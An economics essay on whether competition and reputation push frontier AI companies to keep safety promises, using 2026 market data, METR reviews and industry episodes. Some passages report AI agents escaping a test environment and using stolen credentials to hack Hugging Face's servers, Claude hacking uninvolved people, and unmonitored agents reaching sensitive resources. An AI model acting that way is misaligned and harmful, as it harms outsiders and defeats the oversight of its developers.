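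Carriquiry and Babcock (2004), in *Reputations, Market Structure, and the Choice of Quality Assurance Systems*, study food companies that must decide how strictly to check their suppliers, for example to make sure that eggs sold as free-range really are. They compare a monopoly with two competing firms, first with separate reputations and then with a shared one. Their monopolist sells until customers discover a false claim and then loses the market for good. If it earns π a year and keeps customers' trust from one year to the next with probability m, its expected profits are worth

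**π / (1 − δm)**

where δ is again today's value of a dollar received next year. Stricter checks raise m but cost money. Carriquiry and Babcock find that a monopolist checks more strictly when customers are better at discovering the truth.

The same formula can show the effect of shared blame. Suppose an egg company earns $100 a year with lax checks, which let through a false batch in one year out of ten. Strict checks cost $35 a year and reduce that to one year in a hundred. Customers discover half of all false batches, and the interest rate is 5 percent. When the company shares a name with its rival, it keeps its business only if neither company's eggs cause a scandal.

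| Company's situation | Value with lax checks | Value with strict checks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own name | $1,050 | $1,241 | Strict |
| Name shared with a strict rival | $1,002 | $1,138 | Strict |
| Name shared with a lax rival | $712 | $652 | Lax |

In Carriquiry and Babcock's analysis, a company with its own name chooses strict checks. Two companies that share a name may both be strict or both be lax, depending on what each expects of the other. If both are lax, neither gains by improving alone, since the other will probably ruin the name before long. Either would gain by selling under its own name. Carriquiry and Babcock present this as a reason many food companies try to make their products recognisable.

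### When sharing a name helps

A shared name can also strengthen a firm's incentive, because it keeps customers from becoming too sure of any one firm. Like Hörner's monopolist, a firm gains little from further effort when its customers have no doubts about it. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) illustrates this with two drivers, Adam and Brian, who work for a limousine service. Competent drivers can give a good ride if they make an effort. The service can publish reviews under each driver's name or only under its own.

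Suppose 80 percent of drivers are competent. A competent driver who makes an effort gives a good ride nine times in ten, and an incompetent driver never does. A good ride is worth $1 to a customer, who sees the last two reviews and expects competent drivers to make an effort.

If the reviews name the driver, one good review proves that Adam is competent. Customers will then pay 90 cents whether his next review is good or bad, so another good ride brings him no immediate reward. If the reviews name only the company, one good review proves that at least one driver is competent but not which one. After two good reviews, customers are 94 percent sure that the driver they get will be competent, and they pay 85 cents. After one good and one bad, they are 71 percent sure and pay 64 cents, so a bad second ride lowers the drivers' next fare by 21 cents.

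Sharing a reputation eventually tempts each driver to rely on the other, because Brian's good rides will keep the company's reputation up even if Adam gives a bad one. Neeman and colleagues find that the benefit of sharing outweighs this drawback when firms care enough about the near future, and that it can do so even for patient firms if effort by a competent firm almost always succeeds.

The benefit of a shared name also depends on the product. When only experts can produce a good result, as with fine watches, a shared name helps if most firms are competent, which may be why Swiss watchmakers advertise their country. When the difficulty is avoiding mistakes, a single failure can prove a firm incompetent and leave it with no reason to try. A shared name then helps most if customers expect most firms to be bad, because it lets a firm recover from a failure. This model leaves out price competition,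 so it doesn't show whether the benefit would survive a price war.

Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Economics of Collective Brands* that some firms sell too little for customers to learn much about them, and that a shared brand gives customers more evidence of past quality. This resembles Klerman's argument that larger sales make cheating easier to detect. In Nocke and Strausz's *Collective Brand Reputation* (2023), pooled evidence helps to discipline a company whose conduct affects quality in every market, such as a franchisor, but local outlets are tempted to free-ride on the shared reputation.

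Even with these benefits, a large group is less trustworthy than a small one. Neeman and colleagues show that the more firms share a name, the more impatient they must be for the advantage to survive, because each firm has more partners to rely on, and customers learn less from its results about the firm they will deal with next.

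## Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI suppliers

The models give different results for concentration because they rest on different assumptions about a firm's profits, how freely its customers can leave and how likely they are to discover that it cheated. For frontier AI suppliers, evidence from 2026 settles some of these points and leaves others open. Much of that evidence consists of market-research estimates, company accounts and data from a single online marketplace. The evidence also covers Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October, far better than its rivals.

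### Concentration

Consumer chat is highly concentrated, though the degree depends on whether one counts users or visits. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives June estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of users, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 percent, and no other service had 5 percent. The squares of the three largest shares add up to 3,026, and the smaller services add at most about 75, so the HHI was between 3,000 and 3,100. That is well above 1,800, the American agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

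The HHI more than doubles when market share is measured by visits. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had over 81 percent of the web and app sessions at six chatbots in September. The HHI was therefore at least 6,600, regardless of how the other five divided the rest.

The two estimates come from different firms and measure different things. Sensor Tower's shares match the three services' audiences of 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini evidently counts once for each. If that person opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week, they add one user to each service but 70 times as many sessions to ChatGPT. Sessions better indicate how much business a company could lose, while user counts better indicate how many people already know an alternative.

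Developers and businesses usually reach a model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it requests, and they pay by the token, a fragment of text. This market is less concentrated. Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that its HHI fell in three years from 4,558 to 2,086, about the score of a market with five equal firms.

The leading American companies no longer have most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the July share of closed models from the four largest American laboratories at 23 percent. Only a closed model's maker and its chosen partners can run it. These laboratories' share of spending was probably much larger, because closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in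 mid-2025, while open ones cost $0.23. At those prices, 23 percent of the tokens would bring in about 71 percent of the money if all the other tokens went to open models.

Figures for business use are scarce. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) gives Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code 54 percent of the enterprise coding market. That share alone puts the market's HHI above 2,900, and the HHI would be about 5,000 if a single rival held the rest of the market.

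The two largest specialist companies count revenue differently, which makes it an unreliable basis for an index of the whole industry. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its cut of about 20 cents, while Anthropic records the whole dollar, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. If two companies used these different methods and had equal sales, all through cloud companies, they would appear to have 83 and 17 percent of the market, and an HHI of 7,200 instead of 5,000.

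### Present profits and expected ones

The leading AI companies have little premium to protect, judging by their present profits. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That margin excludes the expense of shares given to employees and some charitable donations. Sacra, a research firm, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz attributes an earlier loss of this kind to the rising value of Anthropic's shares.

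OpenAI's most recent full accounts show worse results. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to an audited statement obtained by a journalist and discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Investors accept such results because they expect much larger profits later. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation makes sense only if revenue reaches $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the present rate. An operating profit of 11 percent on today's revenue is about $7.4 billion a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that income would be worth $74 billion if it continued forever, or about 8 percent of the valuation. More than nine-tenths of the value Anthropic could lose therefore depends on business it doesn't have yet.

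This still counts as a reputational stake, because the condition for honesty depends on future rather than present profits. But its size depends on investors' beliefs, since they will lower their valuation of a company over a broken promise only if they think it will reduce sales or bring penalties. Large sums depend on that judgement. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter.

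Anthropic also needs to keep growing. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. These commitments increase the penalty for breaking a safety promise, because Anthropic would suffer badly if customers or lenders lost confidence in it. They also increase the temptation to break one, because delaying a new model to finish its safety tests would hurt the company too.

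Kranton worried that price competition would remove the premium altogether. Du finds that this is happening to cheaper models, whose prices halve in about 1.1 years at the bottom of the range and 1.55 years in the middle. But the prices of the most capable models, which safety promises mostly concern, show no steady decline.

Suppliers of advanced models also seem unlikely to win many customers by charging less. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that models priced 10 percent lower get only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If a 10 percent discount had the same effect, the seller would lose over 9 percent of its revenue. However, the estimate compares different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, so customers could still respond strongly to a price cut on any one model.

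Anthropic's margins have fallen recently more because of costs than because of discounts. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter but 1.72 times in the third, and that Anthropic blamed the drop on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

### How easily customers leave

OpenRouter's customers can switch suppliers about as easily as Hörner's coffee drinkers. They can redirect requests to another company's model with little technical work, and many use several models at once. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a model loses traffic on OpenRouter because the applications that use it gradually move their requests to other models, not because those applications disappear.

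Market share can therefore change quickly. Closed models had about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, but by July 2026 those of the four leading American laboratories had 23 percent. Their total use was still rising, so the newcomers mostly won new traffic. Losing new business is a serious penalty for companies whose value depends on growth, but it isn't the mass loss of existing customers that disciplines firms in Hörner's model.

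Customers can also switch models most easily on OpenRouter. It excludes large companies with negotiated contracts, and Futurum Group estimates that businesses provide about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* predicts that businesses will switch more slowly once they have tested and approved a model as part of their own systems. To change models, for example, an insurer that uses an AI agent to process claims would have to reconnect the agent to its records, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and test the whole system again.

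Even on OpenRouter, many buyers stayed with closed models in 2025, although open ones offered about 90 percent of the performance for an eighth of the price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving to open models would have been worth about $25 billion a year to the world's AI users, and treats this as evidence of switching costs. Buyers may instead have thought the last 10 percent of performance was worth the higher price. Either way, customers who won't switch to save that much are unlikely to switch over a safety test.

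Consumers can switch chatbots more easily, and some have. ChatGPT had more than half of all chatbot users until January 2026 but had fallen below half by June, although Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, notes that it still had over a billion monthly users. Monavista Daily attributes such changes to brand trust, useful features and annoyance at advertising, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

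Business customers have mostly had other complaints. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' shock at the cost of AI and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 firms in which 40 percent reported savings of less than 10 percent. Some customers may therefore buy less AI from anyone. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly on rivals' better models.

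Bolton and colleagues' experiment suggested that customers who leave for such reasons don't make a company more honest. Keeping a safety promise does little to retain a business customer that will move to whichever model tops the rankings next spring. None of these data show what share of customers would leave because a company had broken such a promise, which is what matters for the condition.

### What outsiders can check

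Anyone can check whether a company has published the safety report it promised. Testing a released model is harder but possible. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that these were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For the next version, in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

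Many of the most important promises concern what happens inside the company, where customers do not see it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, isolates models during training and reviews a model before employees may use it.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR the claim that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently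 ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is the most troubling for a theory of reputation, because customers can punish a firm only for what they know, and here the firm's choice of what to publish made its safeguards look better. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

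Other reviews found similar gaps. In May, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and relied partly on evidence that had appeared later. In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

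METR could find these discrepancies because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access, since the company could not publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors. The new access also has limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though they could publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing.

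Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the companies, and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. These are good reasons not to compare METR with a bank regulator. But an evaluator can affect a company's reputation without legal powers, as long as it learns of broken promises and is free to tell people about them.

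Reputational incentives also depend on promises being precise enough for others to tell when they are broken. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. When a company promises to keep risk "low", even an evaluator with full access may be unable to say whether it has done so.

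### Why more sales do not reveal a skipped test

Klerman's argument that a high volume of sales exposes cheating applies to faults that users encounter directly. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in ten million conversations, and the service handles billions of conversations, many users will soon see that advice.

A skipped test leaves no such evidence. All copies of a model behave the same way whether or not the company tested it first, so users can learn how safe the model is but not whether it was tested. Suppose that 2 percent of properly tested models and 3 percent of untested ones cause a scandal. Customers who were 90 percent sure that a company tested its model should still be 86 percent sure after a scandal, because tested models cause scandals too. In Hörner's formula, the premium needed to keep the company honest would be 98 times as large as if customers always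 discovered cheating. Doubling the company's sales would change none of these numbers if the model was already used enough to expose any serious fault.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material. The gap concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. Claude had hundreds of millions of users by then, but its popularity did not expose the gap any sooner.

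Companies sometimes disclose their own safety problems voluntarily. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several alarming disclosures of this kind by Anthropic, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. If customers punished such admissions, a rival that kept quiet would gain. Without an outside evaluator, a company's reputation for safety may depend as much on what it conceals as on what it does.

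An invented example shows how detection and exit combine. PitchBook estimates Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, at about 44 percent. Suppose a supplier with this margin spends 5 cents of each dollar of revenue on promised safety work and would otherwise keep the money. Suppose also that customers who stay after a broken promise keep paying the same price, that the company then stops the work permanently, and that the interest rate is 10 percent. Under the general condition, keeping the promise is more profitable than breaking it only if enough customers would leave.

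| Chance that a year's cheating becomes known | Share of customers who must be ready to leave |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 61% |
| 1% | Honesty never pays |

The prospect of losing a few principled customers is enough to make a company with a healthy margin keep its safety promises when lapses are likely to be detected, but even the prospect of losing every customer isn't enough when detection is very unlikely. More rivals would increase the share of customers who leave, but would not make a hidden lapse easier to find.

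### How long the future lasts

These calculations assume that business goes on much as before, but some people in the industry expect it not to. According to Mowshowitz's account of the share filing, Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop" by having AI systems develop better ones, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In June, METR thought that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

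A company that expects such a race to end soon may care less about customers' future trust, because its customers will have nowhere better to go if it wins a decisive lead, and it may have no customers if it loses. The race also increases the gain from breaking a safety promise, since skipping a month of tests saves the company a month in the race as well as the cost of the tests.

But a race can also make trust more valuable. The profits at stake may grow quickly during the race, and a company needs investors, employees and business customers to keep competing. Klein and Leffler's argument that a known final year undermines honesty in every earlier year doesn't apply, because nobody knows when the race will end.

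The balance depends on how likely the race is to end and how fast income grows. An income of $1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $10 at an interest rate of 10 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that the race ends and the income stops, it is worth only $1.75. If the income also grows by 40 percent a year while it lasts, it is worth $5.83. In the example above, with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the share of customers who must be ready to leave is 20 percent in the first case, 69 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third.

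Anthropic's leaders could keep a costly promise that ordinary shareholders would want them to break. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest can choose most of the board. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

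AI companies could also break a safety promise for what they consider good reasons. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can do much more to raise the industry's standards if it is among the leaders. Someone who believes this may think a delay threatens safety if it lets a less careful rival get ahead. Outsiders can't see how long the race will last or how strongly a company holds such convictions, so customers can't easily tell how much it values their trust.

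### Who gets hurt

Customers suffer directly from everyday failures. A lawyer whose AI assistant invents a precedent has good reason to try another company's product, and the models of experience goods fit this case well. But the August report deals with misaligned AI, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. A business that uses Claude to write software would be no more likely than anyone else to be harmed by a weapon that a stranger built with Claude's help.

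Some incidents have already harmed outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* refers to cases of Claude hacking uninvolved people, and METR has investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These incidents are closer to the electroplating company's toxic waste than to a bad water test.

There is no sign that consumers left OpenAI over events of this kind. Cotra wrote in late September of a "recent wave of misalignment incidents", and ChatGPT had a record 61.35 billion sessions that month. This is weak evidence, because use might have grown even faster without the incidents, and no study has compared affected and unaffected companies as Barrage and colleagues did for BP. But OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety, so something other than lost users seems to have prompted them.

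If people blamed the whole industry for such incidents, concentration would make each company bear more of the damage it caused. The company responsible would bear an average of about 30 percent of the loss based on June's user shares, and about two-thirds based on September's session shares. Anthropic would bear about a tenth based on user shares. Nobody has measured whether customers blame the whole industry or only the company at fault.

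For the worst accidents, losing its reputation is too small a penalty for a company, even if every customer leaves. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. Preventing this would be worth $10 billion a year to society. But a company worth $965 billion can't lose more than its whole value, so prevention would be worth less than $1 billion a year to its owners. If the disaster also destroyed the company's market, customers' distrust would add nothing to the loss. The reputational penalty also comes only after the accident, so it can deter a company that foresees the danger but not one that wrongly believes its model is safe.

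### The models' assumptions compared with the evidence

| Model | What it assumes | Evidence on frontier AI suppliers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler: premium | A trusted firm has profits to lose | Thin or negative profits now, but very large expected ones | Holds, if investors' expectations are right |
| Klein and Leffler: detection | Customers soon learn of any cheating | Outsiders learn of internal lapses mainly from the company or evaluators it admits | Holds for everyday faults; fails for internal tests |
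| Klein and Leffler: horizon | No known final period | A race might end soon, but nobody knows when | Holds, but the discount rate is unknown |
| Klerman | Each sale is another chance to catch the firm | Heavy use exposes faults in a model but not a skipped test | Holds for everyday faults; fails for internal tests |
| Kranton | A temporary price cut wins lasting customers | Prices of cheap models fall fast; those of the most capable show no steady decline | Unknown for the most capable models |
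| Hörner | Customers leave at no cost over a slight doubt | Developers on OpenRouter move easily; large businesses move slowly | Holds for some developers; fails for most businesses |
| Bar-Isaac | Rivals offer an alternative that customers trust more | Several capable rivals exist, but customers can't compare their internal safety work | Holds for performance; unknown for safety |
| Dana and Fong | A few firms restrain their prices and would stop if one cheated | High prices for the best models could reflect quality or costs instead | Unknown |
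| Karpoff and colleagues | Customers are unaffected by harm to outsiders | Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who are not customers | Holds for catastrophic risks |
| McQuade and colleagues | Buyers judge all firms by the industry's average | Users know which company's model they use, but may still blame the whole industry | Unknown |

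## What AI companies have done with their safety promises under competition

Since 2022, AI companies have often cited their rivals to explain why they were careful or why they had become less careful. Customers have also turned against one company, at least briefly, but over a military contract rather than a broken safety promise. Each episode has more than one plausible explanation, so together they are weaker evidence than the studies of credit ratings or emissions tests.

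### Google before and after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot called LaMDA but was in no hurry to release it to the public. At a company meeting, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that giving people wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a startup, so Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* carries his remarks in an excerpt from a CNBC report.

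Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that reputation constrains an established AI company more than a newcomer. Dean's answer is direct evidence that Google's managers believed this too. A chatbot that made things up could also have damaged trust in Google's search engine.

Google's caution did not last. At the same meeting, according to Slashdot, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called 2023 a "point of inflection" for conversational AI and said Google could "ship new stuff". Google announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft, which had just announced a chatbot for its own search engine. Despite suffering the kind of embarrassment that Dean feared, Google opened Bard to the public in March.

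Google's reputation was worth about as much in March as in December, but competition had raised S, the term in the condition for honesty that represents the gain from being less careful. While nobody else had a popular chatbot, Google lost few users by waiting. Once ChatGPT was available, every month of caution gave OpenAI time to win them.

Google may have had other reasons to wait. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results and left less room for advertisements. Executives facing worried employees also had a motive to present the delay as caution. Dean was talking about wrong answers, which users can catch themselves, so his remarks are weak evidence of how Google would treat a promise that only its own staff could check.

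### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. The reasoning seems to be that one company's restraint protects the public less once another company has released a similarly dangerous system. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats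 to human survival.

Anthropic went further in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February, it replaced the policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped that pledge. One executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

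Anthropic (2026) gave a broader explanation in its announcement, saying that more than two years' experience had revealed the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and that the new version would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July. The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

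Both companies announced the change, so neither cheated in the economists' sense. They behaved more like a laboratory that openly stops offering the full test. Such a laboratory would normally have to cut its price, but there is no sign that Anthropic's customers demanded a discount. By August the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"* (Kahn, 2026).

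A promise that lapses when a rival misbehaves is less likely to last in a market with many rivals. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance every year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, whatever the others do.

| Rivals | Chance that at least one does so within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 93% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99% |

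With one rival, the promise will more likely than not survive for five years, but with five rivals it almost certainly won't. A company with fewer rivals is less likely to have one that behaves badly, so concentration helps here even if it changes nobody's profits or customers. These estimates overstate the danger if OpenAI applies its four conditions strictly.

A conditional promise can also deter the rival from dropping its own safeguards. Suppose a company that drops its safeguards gains $10 million a year by releasing models sooner than a careful competitor, but pays $3 million a year for the resulting accidents. If the competitor will stay careful regardless, the company nets $7 million every year. If the competitor will drop its safeguards a year later, the company loses its advantage after the first year but keeps paying for accidents. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the first year's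 $7 million is worth $6.4 million today and the later losses cost $27.3 million, so the company keeps its safeguards. In Dana and Fong's model, firms discipline one another in much the same way, by threatening to abandon their restraint on prices. But the threat works only if each company can see whether the other has kept its safeguards, and much safety work is hidden from competitors.

The companies may simply have wanted more freedom and used their rivals as an excuse. Anthropic may also have found its old thresholds hard to apply, as its reference to shortcomings suggests. If rivals were the real obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to accept a binding limit on all developers, and by the autumn it was asking for one.

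### Users who left ChatGPT over a military contract

Four days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chatbot, Claude, became the most popular iPhone app in the United States. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and some users called for a boycott.

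Sensor Tower (2026) found that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 percent on Saturday from the day before. From Saturday to Tuesday 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's level, and the average was still climbing. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads. The Inquirer reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 percent that Saturday.

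A big percentage increase in uninstalls can be a small loss of users. If one user in a thousand normally removes an app each day, tripling that rate for four days removes an extra 0.8 percent of users. People can also download Claude and keep ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's figures cover only the first four days, too short a period to show how long the effect lasted. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users was lower in June than in January, but Gemini was competing for the same people, and ChatGPT's sessions reached a record in September.

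The episode fits the idea of an exit threat. OpenAI had announced the deal, so users didn't need an evaluator to learn about it, and they could download a similar free app in a minute. The publicity probably also helped Claude, because many people must have heard of it for the first time that weekend. Some users may have been protesting against the government more than against OpenAI.

But the users were objecting to military work. OpenAI had not broken its safety framework, and the company they rewarded had just weakened its own. Most of them may not have heard about the pause pledge, or may have cared less about a hypothetical pause than about weapons and surveillance. Either way, a company can't infer from that weekend that customers would leave if it skipped a safety test.

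Anthropic also lost a customer by keeping its restrictions. The Pentagon wanted fewer of them, much as the driver of a polluting car wants a garage with a lenient emissions test, and OpenAI was willing to take the business. To replace the $200 million contract, Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. That is plausible for a service with Claude's audience, but the government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could discourage other customers. Competition therefore let consumers reward Anthropic for its restrictions, but it also let the government avoid them by switching to another developer.

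### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

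In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

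OpenAI said, without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, and worried that its statements about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

There are no known counts of departing customers like those from February. One likely reason is that the October dispute is much harder for an outsider to judge. Each side gave a different account of private conversations, and a customer could reasonably have believed either, whereas in February OpenAI had announced the contract that people objected to.

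The dismissals matter more for detection than for immediate sales, because outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to look for. Suppose frank employees raise the chance of discovering a year's lapse from 2 to 10 percent. If they fell silent, the share of customers in the earlier AI supplier example who must be ready to leave would rise from 20 to 61 percent.

OpenAI's account is consistent with a real breach of confidentiality. Evaluators also have some interest in strict rules, because a company that can't trust its staff to protect secrets may let fewer outsiders in. But dismissals without a public explanation can frighten even careful employees.

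Employees can also punish a company by leaving it, and they know far more than customers about what happens inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives this kind of pressure the most weight (Amodei 2026). He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people, and that customers only sometimes have a similar effect.

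Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". It depends on rivals, because a researcher with only one possible employer can't threaten to work elsewhere. It also depends on recruits saying what they think. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in defending the theory because he gives it as a reason for founding Anthropic.

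### Why compliance scores cannot settle the question

Comparing how well each company keeps its promises with its market share would prove very little, because there are so few companies. Only three chatbots had more than 5 percent of users in June 2026. Even if their makers' scores for keeping promises had nothing to do with size, there would be a one in six chance that the largest came first and the smallest last.

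Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. The table shows how strong the correlation between two rankings must be to meet that standard, whether it is positive or negative. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Companies scored | Rank correlation needed |
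|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible to reach |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.50 |

Researchers could detect a fairly strong relationship with an index of all sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but they would need about 29 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Many of the sixteen are also not frontier suppliers, so their promises are easier for them to keep.

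Market share also differs from concentration, because all companies in one market face the same HHI, whatever their size. Comparing them might show whether large companies keep more promises than small ones, but not whether either group would keep more if there were fewer competitors. Becker and Milbourn could study competition among rating agencies because Fitch had gained more market share in some industries than in others. A similar study of AI would need several separate markets, or one market whose concentration changed for reasons unrelated to safety.

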